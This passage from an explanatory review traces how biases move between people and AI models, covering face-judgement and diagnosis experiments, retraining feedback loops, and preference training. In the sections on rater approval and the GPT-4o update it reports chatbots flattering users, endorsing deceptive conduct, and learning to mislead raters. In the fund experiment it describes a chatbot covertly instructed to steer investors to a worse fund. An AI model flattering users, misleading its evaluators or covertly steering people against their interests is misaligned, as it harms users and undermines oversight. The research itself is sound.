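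The experiment covers one round of a loop, from people to a model and back to people. To complete a second round, the researchers would have had to train another classifier on the new group's answers. The first group's bias also faded by itself, from 56.7% "more sad" answers in the first quarter of the session to 51.9% afterwards, so a classifier trained only on the later answers would have had less bias to learn.

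### Why the classifier amplified it

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the classifier exaggerated the bias because the participants' answers were so often wrong. To test this, they trained the classifier on four sets of labels. Bias here means the number of percentage points above the correct 50%.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
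| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, tilted towards "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

A model that has to match as many labels as possible does best on an unclear case by choosing the more common label. Suppose it can't tell 100 sets apart, and 53 of them have the label "more sad". If it answers "more sad" every time, it matches 53 labels. If it gives that answer at random 53% of the time, it matches only about 50. So a 53% majority in the labels becomes 100% in the output, as happened with the random labels. When nearly all the labels are correct, the model can judge most sets from the faces, so it gains little by favoring either label.

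The hiring and welfare models described earlier are trained on managers' ratings and investigators' verdicts, which are also inconsistent. A small prejudice in such noisy labels can grow during training, even if everyone is well represented in the data.

### Human partners and swapped labels

For comparison, the researchers replaced the classifier with people. Fifty participants saw the first group's answers to 100 sets and then judged ten new sets alone. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 people then worked with these participants' answers, and their own answers did not change significantly.

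Two more groups of 50 had one kind of partner but were told they had the other. The table shows the average rise in "more sad" answers over each group's baseline, and how often people changed an answer that differed from their partner's.

| Partner | What people were told | Average rise (points) | Answers changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | Human | 3.9 | 17% |
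| Human | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| Human | Human | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

The first two rows compare only the use stage, since the classifier's answers were the same and only people's belief about their source differed. People who thought the answers came from a person still picked up the bias, but more slowly. Belief had an even larger effect on whether people changed their answers after a disagreement. They did so almost three times as often when they thought their human partner was an AI.

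The human partners were much less biased than the classifier, so the experiment does not show that people would resist an equally biased person. Glickman and Sharot also point out that an AI's answers tend to be more consistent than a person's, which makes any pattern in them easier to learn. And if people have reason to think the AI is better at the task, it is rational to learn from it.

### Accurate, biased and noisy advice

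The same process can improve people's judgment. In a second experiment, 120 people watched a group of dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They did 30 trials with each of three simple programs. One was always correct, one gave answers that were about 25 points too high on average, and one made errors that were just as large but randomly too high or too low. Again, participants gave their own estimates first.

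With the accurate program, participants' average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. The noisy program caused no detectable bias, so people picked up errors only when the errors ran in one direction. The effects were larger when new groups of 50 used a single program for five blocks of trials. The accurate program cut the average error by 3.6 points, and the biased one shifted estimates by 5.0 points.

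Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them most, but the researchers measured just as much influence from the biased one. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) describes a related study, then under review, in which unbiased advice from a disease-screening tool helped users take account of how common different diseases are.

### Generated pictures of financial managers

For a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes images from written descriptions. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

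Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (P = 0.02), and Glickman and Sharot found the same effect in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

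This is the most realistic of their experiments, since people scroll past such pictures in everyday life, but its result is the hardest to interpret. Nobody can tell from a face who manages money, so the question had no right answer. Someone who believed that White men were the largest of the six groups, even slightly, could reasonably have picked the White man every time. Participants also answered the same question just before and after seeing the pictures, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

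### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens after people stop getting help from a biased AI. They invented a disease and a simple rule for diagnosing it from tissue samples, each a square of dark and light cells. For half the participants, samples with more dark cells were positive, and for the other half the rule was reversed. A simulated AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always got wrong.

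In one experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples with or without the AI, and then 25 more on their own. In another, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without. The table shows how often participants in both experiments misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then alone (60 and 25 samples) | 35% | 18% |
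| Alone throughout (60 and 25 samples) | 6% | 5% |
| AI, then alone (40 and 40 samples) | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then AI (40 and 40 samples) | 7% | 37% |

People who worked alone found the task easy, but those who had used the AI kept making its mistake when they worked without it. People in the last group practised successfully on 40 samples before the AI was turned on, but the practice didn't protect them from its mistake. In the second experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes by the AI, but noticing them didn't fully protect people.

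The bias also spread to samples that the AI had never labelled. Some samples in the unaided phase had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither label was correct under the rule. People who had just used the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five such samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it. The first experiment gave a similar result, with averages of 2.9 and 2.2 respectively.

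Vicente and Matute suggest that participants either learned a new rule from the AI or needed time to start examining the samples carefully again. The answers on the equal samples favour the first explanation, because carelessness would not push answers in one direction. The drop from 35% to 18% fits the second better. Each explanation may be true of different people. Error rates varied so widely between individuals that the averages probably combine some who copied most of the mistakes with many who copied few.

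### Whether a warning helps

Vicente and Matute (2026) tried to prevent this with a short message before the task in three later experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table again gives error rates on the samples that the AI got wrong.

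| Experiment | Message | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | None | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | None | 30% | 28% |
| Third (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but no AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly, whether the AI was on or off. The paper still concludes that the warning worked, because once the AI was off, only the unwarned users did significantly worse than people who had never used it. This is weak evidence, since two groups that hardly differ can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. But in all three experiments, the group warned about errors did 9 to 14 percentage points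 better than the unwarned group once the AI was off, so a warning probably helps somewhat.

The advice to state an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy has less support. The "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the "80% correct" group, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. No message detectably changed how people classified the samples with equal numbers of cells. Warnings about bias can also make people trust a fair model less, according to a study by Gaba and colleagues that Vicente and Matute cite.

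### How large and how lasting the effects are

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In the face experiment, people's own answers moved about three-quarters of the way from their baseline to the classifier's answers. In the first dots experiment, they moved only about 8% of the way towards the biased program's answers. Seeing faces for half a second leaves people unsure, while an answer about dots that is 25 points too high is easier to recognise as wrong. The tissue samples were easy to judge, but people still accepted about a third of the AI's errors.

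All of these effects appeared within a single session. The later tissue experiments took 13 or 14 minutes, including the unaided phase, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long their effect lasts. A bias learned in minutes might fade as quickly. But a doctor or recruiter may use the same system for years, and the bias in the face task was still growing when the session ended.

Most participants were students or people paid to take part online, and in the tissue task both the disease and the AI were fictitious. The researchers could therefore tell exactly which errors came from the AI, but the participants had no professional knowledge to judge it by. The 2026 paper repeats the main finding in new participants, though with the same task and the same researchers. It also cites a case study from a real clinic by Kwong and colleagues (2024), in which doctors' decisions changed after they repeatedly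 saw a model's predictions about children with a kidney condition. Kwong and colleagues believe that the doctors had unintentionally worked out which criteria the model used. A case study cannot rule out other reasons for the change, but it suggests that experts can learn from a model in this way at work.

### Models retrained on their own labels

A bias can also pass directly from one model to the next. In Rotterdam, officials' choices about whom to investigate determined which records existed, but on the internet a model can supply the labels used to train its successor. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analyse an image-tagging program whose users post its tags online, where the developer later collects them to train the next version.

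Suppose a dataset has 300 pictures of women in hospital clothes, 200 labelled "nurse" and 100 labelled "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the more likely label will label every new picture "nurse". If each round adds 60 pictures labelled by the model and 15 labelled correctly by people (10 nurses and 5 doctors), the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 72% after one round and 76% after two, and approaches 93% with further rounds. A model that labelled a random two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse" would mislabel many of them, but the share would stay at 67%.

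In general, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. The stability condition is that the bias of a model's output must stay within a small margin, δ, of the bias of its training data. In symbols,

|bias of the training data − bias of the model's labels| ≤ δ

on average, however the same kinds of picture are labelled. Taori and Hashimoto call this consistent calibration. It concerns how often the model gives each label overall, whereas calibration in the earlier sense concerns whether a score matches what later happens. If the condition holds, and δ does not grow as the dataset does, then the model's bias never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

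((m + k) / m) × δ

A simplified version of the argument explains this limit. After many rounds, the original data are a negligible share of the total, and a share k/(m + k) of the labels comes from models. Let b be the extra bias in the data. The model's extra bias is then at most b + δ, and people's labels add none. In the worst case, b = (b + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives b = kδ/m. Adding the model's own δ gives the limit, kδ/m + δ.

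If δ is 2 percentage points and people label half of the new data, the bias can grow by at most 4 points, however many rounds follow. The limit rises to 10 points if people label a fifth of the new data, and there is no limit if they label none of it.

The researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, half the pictures showed dogs, and models labelled 80% of the new data. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier had fitted its training labels so closely that it reproduced their proportions even when it was unsure. Its accuracy also rose by 1.6 points because it had more data, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen only an improvement.

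The second setting used pictures of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model labelled 90% of them female, so δ was about 20 points and, under the formula, the share labelled female could rise to 100%. After 16 rounds that share was 97%, or 95% when people labelled half the new data. In activities where most of the people were men, the share labelled male rose.

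In the third setting, a small language model completed sentences. When it picked words at random in proportion to their probability, its output changed little over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable sentence, the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the formula's limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and nothing guaranteed that later models would stay within it. Training the model for five times as long brought the figure down to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

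A developer can keep a loop stable by adding human labels or by leaving out the model's own. Google's researchers, for example, began marking their program's translations so that they would not train on them later. Taori and Hashimoto assume, however, that people go on labelling as they did at the start, and the face and tissue experiments give reason to doubt this. If everyone who labels new data has used the model and taken on a share r of its extra bias, the same algebra gives a higher limit:

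((m + k) / m) × δ / (1 − r)

The 8% shift from the first dots experiment raises the limit by less than a tenth, while the three-quarters shift at the end of the face experiment quadruples it. Both experiments measured the shift minutes after people had used the AI, so the limit for a real system depends on how much of the bias remains when people next label data.

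## Chatbots trained on what people approve of

People who label pictures say what the pictures show, but those who help train a chatbot usually say which of its answers they like better. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to give more answers of that kind. Because the label is approval, the chatbot can learn anything that makes an answer pleasing, even if it doesn't make the answer more useful or accurate.

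### From comparisons to a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. It can then continue a text, but it often fails to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and many developers have since used versions of it.

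People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then writes several answers to each of many new requests, and raters rank the answers from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give every answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

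If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it is 73%. Finally, the chatbot answers further requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a program adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The program maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the request, y is the answer, π₀ is the chatbot's probability of giving that answer before this step, and π is its probability now. The second term is a penalty for moving far from the earlier version, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. The developer sets its strength, β.

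The last step can greatly exaggerate a mild preference among raters. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer an agreeable answer to a blunt one, and that the chatbot originally gives each half the time. The reward model reproduces the raters' split, with odds of 1.5 to 1. Maximising the formula raises those odds to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1, they become about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives the agreeable answer 98% of the time. Glickman and Sharot's face classifier exaggerated a small majority in a similar way.

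Approval is often a good proxy for helpfulness. Raters in the OpenAI study preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But raters don't have time to check everything. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers a model wrote before and after this kind of training. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long passages and by 18% on programming problems.

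### Whose approval, and whose writing

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Any two contractors agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons, so the reward model had to average over considerable disagreement. OpenAI's researchers also wrote the contractors' instructions, so the rankings partly reflect the company's own idea of a good answer.

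*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared several models' answers to US opinion poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. Models without feedback training answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models with feedback training answered more like liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, while people over 65 were poorly represented. The raters' views may have caused this shift, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the company's instructions or the sample answers used earlier in training.

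Developers also choose a model's training text, before any rater sees its answers. They discard much of the web as low quality, often with a program that keeps pages resembling Wikipedia, books and popular links. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) ran a filter like the one for GPT-3 on articles from US high-school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correlate with whether news was factual or whether writing had won literary prizes, so it was largely selecting for a familiar style.

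A cruder filter deletes every page that contains a word on a list of obscenities and sexual terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) checked what such a filter had removed from C4, a widely used collection of web text. The filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White American English. A program classified each page's dialect, so these figures are approximate, but a few errors could not explain a gap this wide.

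### What raters reward

Raters reward longer answers, among other things. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a rule that gave longer answers higher scores. In preference tests, training on this rule produced most of the improvement that ordinary feedback training had. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, but the rule rewarded length whether it came from detail or padding.

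Raters also like agreement. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy". *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer won. The paper also tested the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake to a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with a helpful explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the answer that endorsed the mistake 45% of the time.

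People who rate answers, on the other hand, mark down those that express uncertainty, as Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) when they examined collections of ranked answers that developers use for training. The researchers also asked models to state their confidence, and on average 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Raters may have good reason to dislike hedging, since many hedges are empty, but a chatbot trained on such ratings has little incentive to express doubt when it should.

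### Users who are surer than the model

Confident prose might do little harm if readers could still tell when an answer might be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read multiple-choice or short-answer questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its own answer, which ordinary users don't see.

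They measured two differences between users and the model. The calibration gap is the difference in their average confidence. Suppose a model assigns its answers an average probability of 70% and gets 70% of them right, while its users put the chance at 85%. The model is well calibrated, but the users are 15 points too confident. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A user who rates every answer at 70% has the right average but can't tell which answers to doubt.

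People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own probabilities were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. This is a problem when training rewards length, because the length that raters approve of also misleads users.

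The researchers also varied how sure the explanations sounded. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that explanations sounded unsure when the answer was likely to be wrong. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the model's errors that its normal explanations left out.

The wording of an AI's answer also affects how readily people accept it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. People still accepted some wrong answers even when the AI expressed doubt in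 the first person.

Hedging every answer would not help, because people would discount the correct ones too. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models still can't reliably express uncertainty, and that users easily mistake a polished style for reliable content.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For years most feedback came from paid raters, but ChatGPT users can also rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used those ratings directly to train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days. The company described the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

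OpenAI trains such a model on several reward signals at once and decides how much each counts. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a sensible second signal can make training favour flattery, as an example with invented scores shows. The main signal gives an honest answer 7 and an agreeable one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 8. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer scores higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer gets 6.1 and the agreeable one 6.6, so training favours the agreeable answer.

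OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

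The update had passed OpenAI's checks: it scored well on standard tests, and users in a small trial comparing the two versions seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signs from users and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured users' approval, which the new signal also rewarded. Testing a hiring model on ratings from the managers who supplied its training labels has the same weakness.

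This is the clearest public case of how users' approval can change a widely used model. It does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things together and did not publish versions that differed only in that signal. OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when other metrics looked good. In August 2025 it reported in *Introducing GPT-5* that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. This suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. But OpenAI wrote the prompts and defined sycophancy itself, so the figures don't show how its models compare with other companies'.

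People still notice sycophancy in newer chatbots. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing.

### Flattery and the people who receive it

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

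The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

Training a chatbot on those ratings, or on how many users return, would therefore push it towards flattery. The experiments measured what people intended to do shortly afterwards, not whether their relationships suffered. Many personal conflicts also have no correct answer, and someone who has been blaming themselves unfairly may need to hear that they did nothing wrong. But a chatbot that takes the user's side regardless of the facts would also reassure someone who ought to apologise.

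### A chatbot told to promote the worse fund

Financial advice allows a cleaner test, because researchers can offer a choice in which one option is certain to pay less. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran such a test in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, with 3,700 people recruited online. Of these, 2,300 acted as investors, and the rest played human advisers or a bank.

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, worth 25 pence per period, and decided how much to put into an index fund every time. Only then did they see two providers whose funds followed the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. An investor who puts in x units each period ends up with

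(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth

Both funds grow at the same rate, so the better one depends only on x. At 40 units, A gives 38 × 0.91 = 34.6 and B gives 34 × 0.97 = 33.0. At 100 units, A gives 89.2 and B gives 91.2. A is better below 66.7 units and B is better above it, whatever the index does.

Most investors could then exchange up to ten messages with an adviser, either a chatbot or a person. The chatbot was GPT-5 mini, secretly instructed to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. In a second version, the chatbot appeared to come from the investor's bank. Investors knew that another participant, representing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. Human advisers had the same kind of incentive and earned £2.50 if they succeeded. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund. Without advice, 63.7%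 did.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser by profession | 82.2% | 38.4% |

When the researchers asked the chatbot to identify the better fund without promoting either, it succeeded in 99% of 1,000 trials. The harm came from the instruction, which made the provider's interest part of the chatbot's task.

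Knowing that the bank had an interest did not protect people. But the disclosure was vague, and a warning that named the fund the bank was paid to promote might have worked better. Greubel and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which even explicit sponsorship notices did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

Bad advice also misled the group that chose best without advice. Among people who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund on their own, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the other one. Among those who invested less, only 28.1% chose correctly on their own. They gained most from good advice, and 85.6% chose correctly when the bank's chatbot promoted the better fund. Some of the larger investors may have been right by luck, since many investors look only for the lower percentage fee, and the fund with that fee happened to be the better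 one for them.

The chatbot clearly beat ordinary participants whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one, but its lead over professional advisers is uncertain. Only 200 investors received professional advice, and the difference between the chatbot and the professionals in promoting the worse fund could easily have been due to chance.

Investors most often sent a single message whoever advised them, so longer conversations don't explain the chatbot's success. The chatbot wrote longer answers and mentioned fees more often, but these features explained little of its lead. Persuasiveness, scored from 1 to 9, explained more. The chatbot averaged 6.22 and the human advisers 4.73, and adjusting for the score cut the chatbot's lead from 12.2 points to 2.2. However, the researchers had GPT-5 mini assign the scores, and it may favour its own way of arguing. The experiment also didn't include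 a version of the model without feedback training, so it can't show whether training on approval made the chatbot persuasive.

Herweg wants providers to be required to align AI advice with customers' interests and submit to audits, according to a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026). Auditors would have to examine the instructions as well as the model, since the same model gave both the good and the bad advice.

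### Preferring people but following machines

Many people say they would rather take advice from a person, but this preference may not affect how they use advice from AI. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, according to the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026). When first asked, most participants preferred a human to an AI adviser for financial decisions. All participants then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

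In all three experiments, AI advice changed people's investments about as much as human advice did, even though most had wanted a human adviser. In one experiment, which also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but AI advice influenced them no less when they got it. The poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two early experiments, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and one with 578 people over 26. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* reports the same pattern in a total of 716 participants.

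The psychologists did not test whether the advice was good, so being influenced by it was not necessarily a mistake. They also showed participants the advice, whereas outside the laboratory someone who distrusts AI may never ask it anything. In that case, the preference does protect them from bad advice, but they also miss good advice.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI or human advisers have more influence. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants, in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Hinz and co-workers, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, in which customers followed advice more readily when a banker had the final say over it than when it came from AI alone. Real customers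 may care more than participants in an online study about who is responsible for a loss.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a "human superiority effect" in how people respond to advice. Dolan's *People trust human nurses more than AI* (2026) reports that people found nurses more credible than AI for health advice, but that the content of the advice often mattered more than its source. This may explain why a general dislike of AI has so little effect once someone is reading a specific, plausible recommendation.

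People can also give advice too little weight, whoever it comes from. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes research in which people used good advice less than they should have. Advice can also affect people who reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which participants became less confident when supposed AI advice contradicted them, and those who rejected the advice lost more confidence than those who accepted it.

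Trust does not always lead to action either. Cheung's participants found the chatbots more convincing than the human advisers, but they made similar donations whether they had talked to a chatbot, a person or nobody. This may be because people already know how generous they want to be, whereas few of the investors in the Bayreuth experiment could tell which fund was better. If that explains the difference, chatbots have the most influence when users are least able to check their advice.

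That influence can do good. The MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes a chatbot built to correct financial misconceptions, which produced a lasting change in users' beliefs. The researcher who presented the finding cautioned that the effect depended on the type of chatbot.

Trading records show a benefit outside the laboratory. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, followed investors on a US platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points, whereas sycophantic answers might have left investors doing what they already did or encouraged them to pick more shares. Using the assistant also cut the expected return that investors lost through poor diversification by an average of 0.43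 percentage points, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios. Investors chose when to start using the assistant, so some may have started when they were already planning to diversify. Baldinger tried to allow for this by comparing investors who adopted it at different times.

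## How a disparity can be divided among the stages

OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, so it could say only that users' ratings had "likely" contributed to the flattery. Most of the other studies described so far changed only one stage. A hospital or a regulator may want to know how much of a disparity is due to framing, how much to data and how much to use. Often there is no single correct division, because the effect of fixing one stage depends on whether someone has already fixed another.

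### Why the order of repairs matters

Suppose a hospital offers extra care to 60% of the sick patients in one group but only 40% of those in another, a gap of 20 percentage points. It scores patients by predicted cost, and its doctors follow the score without checking the patients' records. The table uses invented numbers to show the gap, in percentage points, for each combination of what the score predicts and whether doctors check the records.

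| | Doctors follow the score | Doctors check the records |
|---|---|---|
| Score predicts cost | 20 | 12 |
| Score predicts illness | 6 | 2 |

If the hospital changes the label first, the gap falls from 20 points to 6, and having doctors check the records then removes 4 more. In that order, framing accounts for 14 points and use for 4. If the doctors start checking the records first, the gap falls from 20 points to 12, and the new label then removes 10 more. Framing then accounts for 10 points and use for 8.

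Both calculations are right. They differ because either repair alone would remove the same 4 points. Some of the patients a better score would rank higher are patients an attentive doctor would have noticed anyway. Adding what each repair achieves alone would count those points twice and give 14 + 8 = 22 points, more than the whole gap.

The Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members, averages over the possible orders. If g is the gap that remains after the repairs in brackets, then

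framing's share = ½ [(g(none) − g(framing)) + (g(use) − g(both))] = ½ [(20 − 6) + (12 − 2)] = 12

The use stage accounts for (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 points. Another 2 points remain after both repairs, and may come from data selection or from something nobody has tested. Adding data selection as a third stage would raise the number of possible repair orders to six and the number of combinations to eight.

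The shares always add up to the total reduction, but splitting the overlap equally is a convention. A hospital that can make only one repair should compare what each removes on its own, 14 points and 8, rather than the shares. A hospital whose doctors already check the records should expect a new label to remove 10 points, not the average of 12.

The effect of one repair can also depend on whether another has already been made. For example, extra résumés might help a hiring model only once its ratings are fair. The share of the disparity attributed to the data is then zero if the résumés are added first and positive if the ratings are corrected first.

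The shares also depend on which repair is chosen, because the effect of framing can only be measured against a particular alternative. In the label experiment on US hospital data, changing the label from total cost to avoidable cost raised the Black share of the high-risk group by 6.9 percentage points, while changing it to chronic conditions raised that share by 12.6 points.

Researchers have applied the Shapley method to narrower divisions. *Who's responsible?* (2019) uses an extended version to divide a face classifier's unequal accuracy between the training images and the learning algorithm. Pictures of Black women contributed most to equal accuracy. The algorithm's share is measured against a baseline algorithm, so a different baseline could change it. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, divide unfairness among a model's inputs. In US census data, they trace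 a gap between the sexes to age, working hours and marital status. A developer can learn from this which inputs to examine, but not whether the fault lies in the label, the sample or the way people use the result.

### Bias, variance and noise

A different division starts from the model's errors. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. They split each group's average error into three parts:

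- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs.
- Bias, in this narrow sense, is the error of the models' typical prediction compared with that best predictor.
- Variance is the error that comes from individual models scattering around the typical prediction.

For groups 0 and 1, the gap in error is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where N, B and V are each group's noise, bias and variance. For yes-or-no predictions, some of the terms carry weights that can be negative, because random variation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. An invented example shows how to read the formula.

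| Part of the error | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference (points) | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8% | 6% | 2 | More informative inputs |
| Bias | 5% | 1% | 4 | A model that fits both groups |
| Variance | 9% | 3% | 6 | More training examples |
| Total | 22% | 10% | 12 | |

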